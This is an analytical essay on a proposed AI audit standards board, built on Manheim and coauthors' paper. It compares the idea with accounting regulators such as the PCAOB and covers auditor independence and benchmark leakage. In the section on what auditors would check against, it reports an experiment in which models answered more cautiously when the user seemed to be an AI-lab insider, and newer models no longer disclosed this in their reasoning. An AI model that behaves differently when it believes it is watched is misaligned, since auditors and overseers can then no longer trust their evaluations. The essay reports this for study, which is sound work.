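# The case for an AI audit standards board modeled on accounting regulators

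## What is an AI audit standards board, and why do Manheim and his coauthors want one?

An AI audit standards board is a proposed institution that would write the rules auditors follow when they examine AI systems and the companies that build them, and would keep revising those rules as the technology changes. The idea comes largely from accounting, where standing boards have done similar work for decades. In an April 2024 preprint, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, David Manheim of the Technion in Haifa and four coauthors argued that AI needs such a board. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) restated the argument, with several changes, in an article of the same title in the journal *AI & Society*.

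### Audits, evaluations and two kinds of standard

An audit is a structured examination done for people who cannot check for themselves. A shareholder cannot go through a company's invoices, so an auditor does it and gives an opinion on the accounts. An AI audit applies the same idea to an AI system or its developer.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it will help a user write a phishing email. An audit is broader. It may include evaluations, but it also covers things no model test can reach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. People also expect more of an audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong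 as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) takes three conditions from aerospace: the auditor is external and independent, the process follows a standard or certification framework, and the evidence comes from the same level as the fault, so finding faults in a whole system requires testing the whole system.

Regulation is different again, because it creates legal duties. Manheim and his coauthors illustrate the difference with an insolvent company. If an auditor finds that a firm's debts exceed its assets, the firm is in trouble, but it has not failed its audit, because audits are meant to reveal such problems. In the same way, an AI auditor could establish whether a developer trained a model on copyrighted books, but lawmakers would decide whether that should be allowed.

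An AI standard, which covers what a system must do or what its vendor must do with it, also differs from an AI audit standard, which covers how an auditor must examine the system and report on it. Both kinds already exist for the management of AI inside companies. BSI, the UK's national standards body, published ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage AI, in late 2023 (BSI, 2025). ISO/IEC 42006 followed in July 2025 and sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify those management systems, rather than for the AI itself (Accountancy Age, *UK moves to regulate AI audit ‘wild west’ with first global standard*, 2025).

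### Why fixed standards fail

Manheim and his coauthors give four reasons why a standard that someone writes once and leaves alone will not work for AI.

The first is speed, and their example is ChatGPT. An audit standard designed for the service at its launch would have covered a text-only chatbot running on one model, GPT-3.5. In less than a year OpenAI moved to GPT-4, then let users submit images, and then connected the image generator DALL-E 3. Each step raised questions that a text-only audit doesn't cover, such as whether an instruction hidden in a photograph can get past the safeguards. Access also changed, from a web page to a programming interface to fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own data. Fine-tuning undermines an old audit the most because it can undo a model's safety training, so a clean result for the standard model is weak evidence about the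 customised one. The following year OpenAI made another major change, from GPT-4o to the reasoning models o1 and o3.

Manheim and his coauthors date ChatGPT's release to mid-2022, but it came out in November 2022. The standard they imagine going out of date by the end of 2023 would therefore have lasted about thirteen months rather than eighteen, which helps their case.

New capabilities are the second reason. Developers often cannot predict what a larger or differently trained model will be able to do. For instance, once image generators began to produce readable text in their pictures, auditors who had checked only chatbots for biased language had reason to check image generators too.

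People also find new uses for a model, including harmful ones, that the author of a test never pictured. The fourth reason, perhaps the most awkward for an auditor, is that the technology around a model changes while the model stays the same. A model that can write code may pose no biological risk today but some risk later, once there are better biological design tools that it can operate. Manheim and his coauthors also give the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that chained together instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Until then, people had assumed that models which only output text could not act like agents, and no internal audit had tested for it.

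Manheim and his coauthors also warn about leakage, which happens when material about a test gets into a model's training data or the developer learns the test's contents some other way. The 2024 preprint describes the simple case, in which the model has been trained on the test questions or ones much like them. The 2025 version adds the example of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Citing a post on the forum LessWrong, Manheim and colleagues say that OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers. They argue that such access can spoil a benchmark even if nobody trains on it. A developer who has the test can try a dozen versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, but that score will be due partly to luck and partly to how well the version fits those particular problems.

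Fixed limits also tend to become targets, a problem for which Manheim and his coauthors cite "Shorrock's Law of Limits". In a hypothetical case, a regulator rules that a model may give useful help in at most 5 of every 100 dangerous test requests. Before the rule, three developers score 2, 3 and 7, an average of 4. The third has to improve. The other two find that their strict filters cost money and annoy customers, and that they get no credit under the rule for scoring 2 instead of 4.9. If all three drift to 4.9, every company complies, but the average is worse than before. The test also has some error, so a model that scores 4.9 may actually be over the limit.

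Manheim and his coauthors also complain about the number of standards. Academics, governments and developers all publish their own, and nobody has the authority to declare one obsolete. A review by Davis and colleagues offers some independent support. It covered 58 papers on AI audits that look beyond the model, at how components and systems work together. The review counted more than 28 approaches, aimed at 33 qualities, and fewer than 5% of the papers referred to an established standard or certification. About two-thirds of the papers propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one, so the count reflects how scattered the literature is more than what auditors do in practice.

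### What the board would do

The remedy has three parts. The first is to audit how a model is developed and monitored as well as the model itself, because some problems, such as tampering with training data, are invisible in the finished model. An auditor would look at how the developer gathered data, examine versions of the model during training, and follow the monitoring after release. One suggestion is that developers write down before training what they expect the model to be able to do. The auditor would then compare the forecast with the result, and a large miss in either direction would be a warning that the developer did not understand what it was building.

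The second part is safety culture, meaning how seriously people in a company take safety when it conflicts with other goals. Aviation and nuclear regulators already examine this. At an AI developer, auditors could survey employees about risk, read the company's register of known dangers, and check for a working procedure to halt a training run. Manheim and his coauthors expect audits to achieve little where managers treat them as a nuisance, because such managers hide problems or do the minimum to fix them.

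The third element is the board itself. Manheim and his coauthors want an institution rather than another document like *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025), a set of recommendations from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE). The board would issue guidance based mostly on principles. A rule might require a developer to state whether it used a particular safety method, but the developer would gain nothing under that rule by using a better one. A principle of transparency would have the developer explain what it did and how well that worked. Manheim and his coauthors accept that some minimum rules are also necessary, provided the board can adapt them.

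Manheim and colleagues sketch three layers of audit that such a board could define, covering the AI system in general, the company's governance, and each application. A model that designs dental implants would face stricter checks than one that designs car parts, and one that makes objects for online games would face the lightest of the three.

Manheim and his coauthors see advantages in internal audits and would ideally like companies to have both internal and external ones. But they argue that an internal audit can't reassure the public, because without outside input it easily becomes safety-washing, the use of audits to look safe without becoming safer. They write that it would be "farcical" for a business to refuse an external audit of its accounts because it had checked them itself, and no better for a business to choose its own standards.

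The second half of that comparison is also their argument against industry-led standards. They praise the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in 2023, as an attempt to get standards written, but worry that it could leave the industry in control of them. They are harsher about Microsoft's "maturity model" for responsible AI, which they describe as an attempt to sidestep regulators. They offer little evidence for that motive, only that maturity models are common where regulation is absent and that this one left out regulators and the public.

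Manheim and his coauthors would let auditors work inside a developer and sign agreements to protect its secrets, because close access to engineers makes for better audits. But they say the agreements themselves should be public, so that readers of a report know what the auditor was not free to tell them. An auditor negotiating alone can hardly insist on this, because the developer can hire someone else. A common standard would take the matter out of the negotiation. They don't dwell on this small point, but it seems to me one of the better practical arguments for a board.

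Manheim and his coauthors also want auditors to report failures that the developer has already fixed. If a company brings an unsafe system to its auditor and repairs whatever the auditor finds, the audit becomes a stage of product development. The repair may also be shallow. A developer can train away a bad behaviour without removing the underlying capability, and a clever prompt or further fine-tuning could then bring the behaviour back. Other developers also can't learn from a failure they never hear about. Auditors could still withhold details that would be dangerous to publish. The authors think a company whose own records show no failures before the audit should arouse suspicion, because a responsible company would have caught some.

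### From the preprint to the journal

The 2024 abstract is more provocative than the 2025 one. In it, Manheim and his coauthors call the creation of auditing standards "actively harmful by proliferating unheeded and inconsistent standards", which is odd because their paper asks for a body to create standards. In the 2025 abstract, they say only that "current approaches" "can be" actively harmful, though they still call the current approach to standards development harmful in the introduction to the journal version. The newer position is easier to defend because it treats standards as useful and holds that uncoordinated standards that nobody maintains may do damage.

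The journal version adds a section on implementation, but it settles very little. Manheim and his coauthors write that the board's structure, funding and governance "will all be critical" and then leave them to a coalition of AI companies, auditors, regulators, governments and international agencies. The same coalition would decide whether the board only publishes standards or also accredits auditors, oversees some tests, or acts as a clearing house for results. That choice matters because a board that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation has power over the whole profession, while one that only publishes guidance can be ignored.

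The coalition was already in the preprint's conclusion, and it fits badly with the rest of the argument. The authors object to companies setting the standards, but they give those same companies a say in deciding the board's powers and funding. They concede that a board alone would not solve regulatory capture.

### Where the argument is weak

The four reasons show that someone must keep revising AI audit standards, but not that a board would revise them fast enough. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as developers adjust models and the software around them. Manheim and his coauthors observe that accounting and workplace-safety bodies routinely issue guidance on new cases, but they don't say how long the guidance takes. They also give a counterexample. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is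 a standing body that regularly updates its cryptography standards, yet they say that standards and regulation still could not keep pace with digital securities. They conclude that independent boards should do the work instead of government, but being independent of government doesn't guarantee that a board would act quickly.

Leakage raises a similar difficulty, because a test is spoiled once its contents get out, no matter who wrote it. A board could replace spoiled tests more readily than a one-off committee could, but it would have to keep the new ones secret, and Manheim and his coauthors also want it to work openly. The likely answer is to publish the principles and methods and keep the test items secret, but they do not work this out.

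Two parts of the paper are also in tension over requirements. One section is headed "Audits should provide transparency, not create requirements". In a later section of the 2025 version, Manheim and his coauthors want standard-setters to define tests that models must pass, both at the outset and when new concerns or capabilities appear, with development or release halted otherwise. The preprint already included must-pass tests for new concerns, so the revision made the demand firmer. The two passages can be reconciled if the auditor only reports the result and somebody else decides the consequences. But then the board is setting requirements, and it needs legal power or a regulator willing to lend its own. A must-pass test is also a fixed limit until the board changes it, so it has the defects that the coauthors describe in fixed limits.

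Finally, the paper misreads the accounting model it relies on. The 2025 version says that the US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) mandate that auditors collect and report material misrepresentations. These boards actually write accounting standards, the rules on what a company's financial statements must show. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2022) explains that FASB sets the accounting principles for the US private sector, while the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the audits of public companies. Neither version of the paper mentions the PCAOB in its text, though it is much closer to what Manheim and his coauthors want. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) makes the reverse mistake, crediting the international accounting standards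 to the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.

The slip matters most for the demand that auditors report failures after the company has fixed them, because financial auditing is only a partial precedent for it. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1301* (2012), an auditor must tell the company's audit committee about corrected misstatements that the company might not have caught without the audit, unless they are clearly trivial, and must discuss what they imply for the company's financial reporting. But the audit committee is part of the company's own board of directors, and AS 1301 does not require the auditor to tell investors or the public. Manheim and his coauthors are asking AI auditors to disclose more than this rule requires of financial auditors.

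## How do the accounting boards work, and what is their record?

Four boards write the main accounting and auditing standards, and only one of them has much power of its own. FASB writes accounting standards for American companies, and the London-based IASB writes them for companies in more than 140 jurisdictions. These standards cover questions such as when a company may count a sale as revenue. The PCAOB and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) write auditing standards, which cover how an auditor should check that the sale took place.

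The IAASB cannot inspect or fine auditors. Its standards bind auditors only in countries that adopt them, and national regulators enforce them. FASB and the IASB depend on governments too. Listed American companies follow FASB's standards because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires it, and the European Union decides whether to endorse each IASB standard. The PCAOB both writes standards and punishes auditors who break them. That makes it the closest analogue to a strong AI audit standards board, and most of the useful evidence concerns it.

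### From peer review to public oversight

Until 2002, American auditors largely regulated themselves. A committee of their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), wrote the auditing standards, and audit firms reviewed one another's work every three years. A Public Oversight Board supervised these reviews, but the profession funded the board.

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. A month later, Deloitte finished a peer review of Andersen and gave it a clean report. Another Andersen client, the telecoms company WorldCom, collapsed in July 2002, and within days Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with only three votes against.

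The Act moved oversight of listed companies' audits from the accounting profession to the new PCAOB. It also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made a company's audit committee, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. The AICPA still writes the standards for audits of private companies.

### How the PCAOB works

The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC controls it closely. The SEC appoints the board's five members for five-year terms, after consulting the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve. Exactly two of the five must be, or have been, certified public accountants. Congress let the SEC dismiss a member only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), and the SEC has since pushed out a chair after each of the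 last two changes of president.

Listed companies pay most of the board's costs through a compulsory fee that rises with their market value, and broker-dealers pay a share. The board therefore doesn't have to ask audit firms for donations or Congress for an annual grant, but the SEC must approve its budget, which is $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

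A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a US-listed company. To change a standard, the board publishes a proposal, takes public comments and votes on a final text, which the SEC must approve before it can take effect.

Most of the staff work on inspections. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. It chooses most of the audits it reviews by risk and some at random, according to Thomson Reuters in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. Inspectors read the working papers, in which auditors record what they checked, and question the people who did the work. The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to contest it. It can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication.

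The PCAOB can also fine auditors, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration. By law it keeps disciplinary cases secret until they are over, as *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* by Cornerstone Research explains. Criticism of a firm's quality controls in an inspection report also stays secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Congress chose this rule to give firms a reason to make repairs, whereas Manheim and his coauthors want AI auditors to report failures even after a developer has repaired them.

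### Does inspection improve audits?

Some governments long refused to admit American inspectors. This allowed Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, to compare two groups of foreign auditors with SEC-registered clients, those the PCAOB could inspect and those it could not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive. Their clients reported serious weaknesses in financial controls more often and showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began, and the difference appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator. Greater caution among auditors could partly explain the extra warnings, but it would not so easily explain the reduced signs of profit manipulation.

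The benefit seems to extend to audits outside the PCAOB's authority. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' clients that had no US listing, across 55 countries. Audit quality rose for these companies too after the PCAOB first inspected their auditor.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, looked instead at the people who use the accounts. When a company announces surprising profits, its share price moves, and it should move further if investors trust the figures. In simplified form:

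R = a + b × U

R is the share's return over the three days around the announcement, adjusted for the market's movement. U is the earnings surprise, the standardised gap between actual earnings per share and the median analyst forecast. The slope b, which economists call the earnings response coefficient, measures how strongly investors react to a given surprise.

The researchers asked whether b rose once the PCAOB began inspecting a company's auditor. The PCAOB did limited inspections of the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) in 2003 and began full inspections of large and small firms in 2004. The researchers compared the clients of large auditors with foreign companies on US exchanges whose auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect. Small auditors had their first inspections over three years, so the researchers compared the clients of those already inspected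 with the clients of those still waiting.

For clients of large auditors, the share-price response to an earnings surprise (b) rose by almost 20%, so a surprise that used to move a share by 5% would now move it by nearly 6%. Clients of small auditors also showed a significant rise. Their inspections mostly began at different times from the other Sarbanes-Oxley reforms, which makes those reforms a less likely explanation. The study measures investors' beliefs about audits, which can be wrong. Two of the three researchers had held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB, though it did not fund their work.

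Together these studies provide good evidence for inspection but much less evidence about the value of writing standards. In its first years the PCAOB inspected auditors largely against rules that the profession had written before Enron, so investors' trust rose while most of the rulebook stayed the same. That is a reason for designers of an AI audit board to care more about whether it can inspect auditors than about how well it drafts standards.

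### The deficiency rate

The PCAOB's best-known figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2025 inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms and found such a deficiency in 23%. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the rates by type of firm:

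| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US network firms (including the Big Four) | 26% | 13% |
| Unaffiliated US firms, inspected yearly | 52% | 18% |
| Unaffiliated US firms, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

In 2023 the overall rate had been 46%, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

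A deficient audit is one in which the auditor signed without a sufficient basis, and the accounts may still be right. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) states that only one of 312 audits inspected in 2025, apparently those of the six largest firms, led the company to restate its accounts. The Center represents the audit firms and has an interest in making deficiencies seem harmless, but the distinction between a deficient audit and incorrect accounts is valid. The deficiency rate in inspections also doesn't measure the share of all audits that are deficient, because inspectors look for problems and choose different audits each year.

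### How KPMG got the inspection list

A firm can also improve its deficiency rate without improving its audits. In 2014 the PCAOB reported deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected, or 46%, up from 34% a year earlier. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts the firm admitted, describes what KPMG did next.

In 2015 KPMG hired an associate director from the PCAOB team that inspected it. Before leaving the PCAOB, he copied the confidential list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year and the criteria for choosing them. He testified that a senior partner told him to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". KPMG had also hired a consultant to predict which audits the PCAOB would select the next year, and the new hire passed on what he knew about the PCAOB's methods.

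The 2015 list was of little use because KPMG had already locked nearly all the working papers. In 2016 senior staff got the new list in time. They had colleagues review the audits chosen for inspection and revise the papers after KPMG had issued its audit reports, and the inspection results improved substantially. In 2017 they got the list again, but others at the firm reported them before anyone altered the papers. KPMG paid $50 million to settle both this misconduct and cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Some auditors had lowered the exams' pass mark by changing the server settings, and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right.

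This is the leakage problem that Manheim et al. describe in AI benchmarks, occurring at one of the Big Four audit firms. The PCAOB guarded its lists closely but could not stop its inspectors from taking jobs with the firms they inspected.

### Standards from 2003

The PCAOB needed rules as soon as it opened, so in April 2003 it adopted the AICPA's existing standards on an interim basis. It has since replaced many of them. The others are still in force "substantially in the form adopted", according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*.

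The rule on what auditors should do about a client's illegal acts dates from a 1988 AICPA text. The PCAOB proposed a replacement in 2023, which some investor advocates supported and audit firms criticised. The board set the proposal aside after Donald Trump won the 2024 election (Ho 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*), and in November 2026 the staff were again drawing up a project plan. The board has made more progress on quality control, though slowly. It adopted a new standard, QC 1000, in 2024, then postponed it by a year and later amended it. The standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, more than 23 years after the interim rules it replaces.

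The PCAOB has taken decades to update some of its rules, even though it has had the permanence, specialist staff and secure funding that Manheim and his coauthors ask for to keep standards current. An old rule isn't necessarily a bad one, but Brundage and colleagues warn that AI changes within months while conventional standards change over years.

In June 2026 the PCAOB asked the public for the first time which standards it should work on and how it should write them (PCAOB, 2026). It is now developing a conceptual framework, a statement of the principles behind its standards, and considering how closely to align those standards with the IAASB's. Its staff also plan guidance on companies' and auditors' use of what the board calls "super intelligence".

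### Political pressure

FASB and the IASB have shown that a board can move very fast, though in circumstances that did not reflect well on them. Fair-value accounting requires companies to report certain assets at their current market price. When trading in mortgage securities largely stopped in 2008, banks had to report enormous losses under this rule, and many argued that the prices came from panic sales and were a poor measure of value.

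European governments and the European Commission pressed the IASB for relief from fair-value accounting. On 13 October 2008 it let banks move some assets out of the fair-value categories, backdated the change to July and skipped its usual public consultation. In the United States, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman in March 2009 that Congress would act if the board did not. FASB published proposals within days, took comments for about two weeks and voted on 2 April. The new guidance gave banks more room to use their own estimates when markets were inactive and let them keep part of some losses out of reported earnings.

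Economists still disagree about how much harm fair-value accounting did in the crisis, so the changes may have had merit, but politicians determined their timing. Sarbanes-Oxley had given FASB a compulsory fee like the PCAOB's so that it would not depend on donors, but secure funding did not protect it from a legislature that could overrule it.

The PCAOB came closer to being abolished. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed it and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then forced out the chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025, and by August 2026 it had replaced every member but one. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, used to work at Ernst & Young.

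The PCAOB's disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, and its fines fell by half, to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). Most of the 37 cases dated from before Williams left. In August 2026 the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). Logothetis, the board's chair, wants inspectors to draw on audit firms' own assessments of where the risks lie, though this might let the inspectors cover more audits (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026).

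Some people distrust the fall in the deficiency rate because of this upheaval. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, explains his doubts in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Based on the trend in earlier years, he would have expected the Big Four's rate to be 14% to 17%, but it was 8%. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in the 2023 inspections to 28% and then to 5%. Kramer estimates the odds that the Big Four's latest improvement happened by chance at 1 in 14,000. He also notes that the PCAOB dated the four firms' previous reports on the same day, but spread the latest ones over nine weeks. He suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after firms complained, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

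The deficiency rates alone don't show why they fell. Small unaffiliated firms improved a lot, which suggests the PCAOB did not favour only the Big Four. It probably did not go easy on everyone either, because the rate for foreign members of the global networks rose. Better auditing could explain some of the fall, as could a change in which audits the inspectors chose. Regulators in other countries have not seen the same improvement. The share of inspected audits with at least one finding has been rising worldwide since 2022, as Accounting Today reported in *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Logothetis says the PCAOB is still trying to identify the causes of its results.

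### Precedents outside accounting

Manheim and his coauthors also draw on aviation, nuclear power, medicines and workplace safety. In the United States, a federal agency with legal powers regulates each of these. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug may go on sale, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration can fine an employer. These agencies are good precedents for outside examination, but weaker ones for an independent board that issues guidance, because companies know the agencies can penalise them if they ignore guidance. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident, is a closer match. It sends teams to examine plants but cannot close one. However, it works alongside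 a federal regulator that has legal powers, and because the industry pays for it, it resembles the industry-led bodies that Manheim and his coauthors distrust. Legal power also does not guarantee up-to-date rules. In 1971 the workplace-safety agency adopted existing exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals, and most still apply.

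## Would the accounting model work for AI?

The PCAOB updates its rules slowly, which is the most obvious reason to doubt that a similar board would work for AI. Other reasons are that AI auditors have few settled rules to check against, that developers choose and pay the people who assess them, and that an audit can reassure the public without examining much.

### Speed

One measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. They work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and most of their tasks involve software. If a board revises a standard every t months, the time horizon grows between revisions by a factor of

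growth = 2^(t / 3.6)

If the length of the tasks that AI models can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold (2^3.33) between yearly revisions of a standard. Over three years it would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold. A standard written for models that could do a one-hour task would then cover models that could do 1,000 hours of work, about half a year of full-time labour for one person.

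METR's time horizon trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, so time horizons would still grow by a factor of between eight and thirteen a year. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But time horizons grow by that much in a little over four months, so the error makes little difference to a board that revises its standards once a year.

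An audit standard doesn't necessarily go out of date as quickly as the AI models it covers. A rule that auditors may not own shares in their clients is as useful for a strong model as for a weak one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standards to set lasting goals but let practices change. Their example of lasting goals is the PCAOB's AS 1000, which sets out the auditor's general duties, such as independence, competence and professional scepticism. The core duties hardly changed when the PCAOB adopted AS 1000 in 2024 to replace interim standards. An AI equivalent might require auditors to test the version of a model that customers use, and leave the choice of tests to guidance that the board could update every month.

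Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit conclusions expire. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and would lapse when any of them changed materially. Aviation and information security already have similar rules. In AI, nobody has agreed how large a change in capability should count as material, and a new board could usefully start by defining that.

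A drawback of flexible methods is that a developer can shop around for the auditor with the easiest ones. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of evidence on audits in many industries, cites a Belgian study in which more rule-based standards reduced auditors' errors and increased their independence. It also cites research suggesting that very detailed standards encourage box-ticking.

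Separating goals from practices answers most of the objection about speed, provided the board can change its methods quickly. It could not if every new test had to go through the same approval process as a PCAOB standard. The board would also have to inspect how auditors used the freedom it gave them.

### What auditors would check against

AI has no rulebook comparable to the accounting standards financial auditors check against. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models reach the top of the scale on existing benchmarks, and evaluators often publish scores without saying how uncertain those scores are.

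Even a well-designed test may mislead, because models may behave better for an auditor who looks like an insider than for a customer. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

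Auditors can verify what a developer says about itself. Suppose a developer says it tested whether the final version of a model would help with biological weapons, and switched on a particular filter for every customer. An auditor can check both claims against the test logs and the live system, even if nobody agrees on how much biological risk is acceptable. This works only if the developer kept proper records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without records made at the time, oversight begins too late.

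Existing law can also supply audit criteria. Raji and colleagues suggest that an auditor should ask whether an advertising platform breaks a specific part of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* turns New York City's law on hiring software into a list of criteria.

If an audit only checks a developer's claims, the developer can limit the audit by choosing which claims to make. The facial-recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this did nothing to settle the legal disputes over how the company had collected its photographs of faces. A developer can also leave its auditor little to check by promising very little, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that current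 regulations mostly require companies to have a safety policy without specifying much of its contents.

In accounting, FASB deals with this by making every company report the same items. AI would need similar disclosure rules before anyone could use audits to compare developers. Writing those rules is FASB's role, so a board modelled only on the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, would not do it. Auditors can start checking developers' claims now, but a better auditing standard won't make those claims more informative.

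### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Only a few companies build frontier models, so an auditor who offends one of them can lose a large part of its income. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need ten clients of equal size to keep each at 10%, or seven to keep each below 15%, and there may not be that many developers. Manheim and his coauthors concede that a board would not solve capture by itself, so preventing it would depend heavily on what else the board's designers add.

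Raji and colleagues examine four remedies: assigning auditors, paying them from a central fund, rotating them, and banning them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

The evidence is strongest for the first two. Drivers who can choose who inspects their car tend to choose lenient inspectors, and emissions-testing stations that fail cars lose customers. In a two-year randomised trial that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund instead of by the factories they audited, were assigned to factories at random, and had some of their readings rechecked. The trial tested these changes together, so the change in payment may explain only part of the improvement.

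Selling other services to clients also seems to make audits worse. Financial auditors produced lower-quality audits for clients who were likely to buy more services later, and emissions-testing stations with more to sell passed more cars that should have failed. However, one study of expert reports on takeovers found no such effect.

The value of rotating auditors is harder to judge. An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that auditors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. But one study of American rules that force the lead partner on a financial audit to rotate found few benefits, apart from more corrections to past accounts in the first two years. A new auditor also has to learn how the company works, which could take months at a frontier developer.

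Auditors who work inside a developer may grow too close to its staff to stay independent, but they would struggle to do their work from outside. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors inside is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, fears that auditors will make friends with the staff and stop criticising them. But he also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none.

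Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run the central fund, partly because competitors who pool their money can run into antitrust law. The non-profit would set eligibility rules for assessors, such as requiring a record of finding weaknesses in models and good security of their own.

Assigning auditors and paying them centrally would remove much of their dependence on the developer. In financial auditing, however, listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and the compulsory fee supports the PCAOB, not the audits. An AI audit system that closely followed the accounting model would therefore share one of its main weaknesses. Even with assigned auditors and central payment, a few rich developers could still lobby the board or weaken it by hiring its staff.

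### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for an oversight body. They want governments to set up a non-profit, modeled on the PCAOB, that would write baseline standards for frontier AI auditors and check that auditors followed them. A government would have final approval of the standards. The body would accredit auditors, revoke the accreditation of bad ones, and fine serious offenders or refer them to the authorities. It could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

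The body could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This would be a stronger test than the PCAOB's inspections, which mostly review the first auditor's working papers. If the two auditors disagreed, either one had done poor work or the method was unreliable. An unreliable method is a real possibility because the field has so few settled measures. However, repeating an audit is expensive and requires qualified auditors, who are already scarce.

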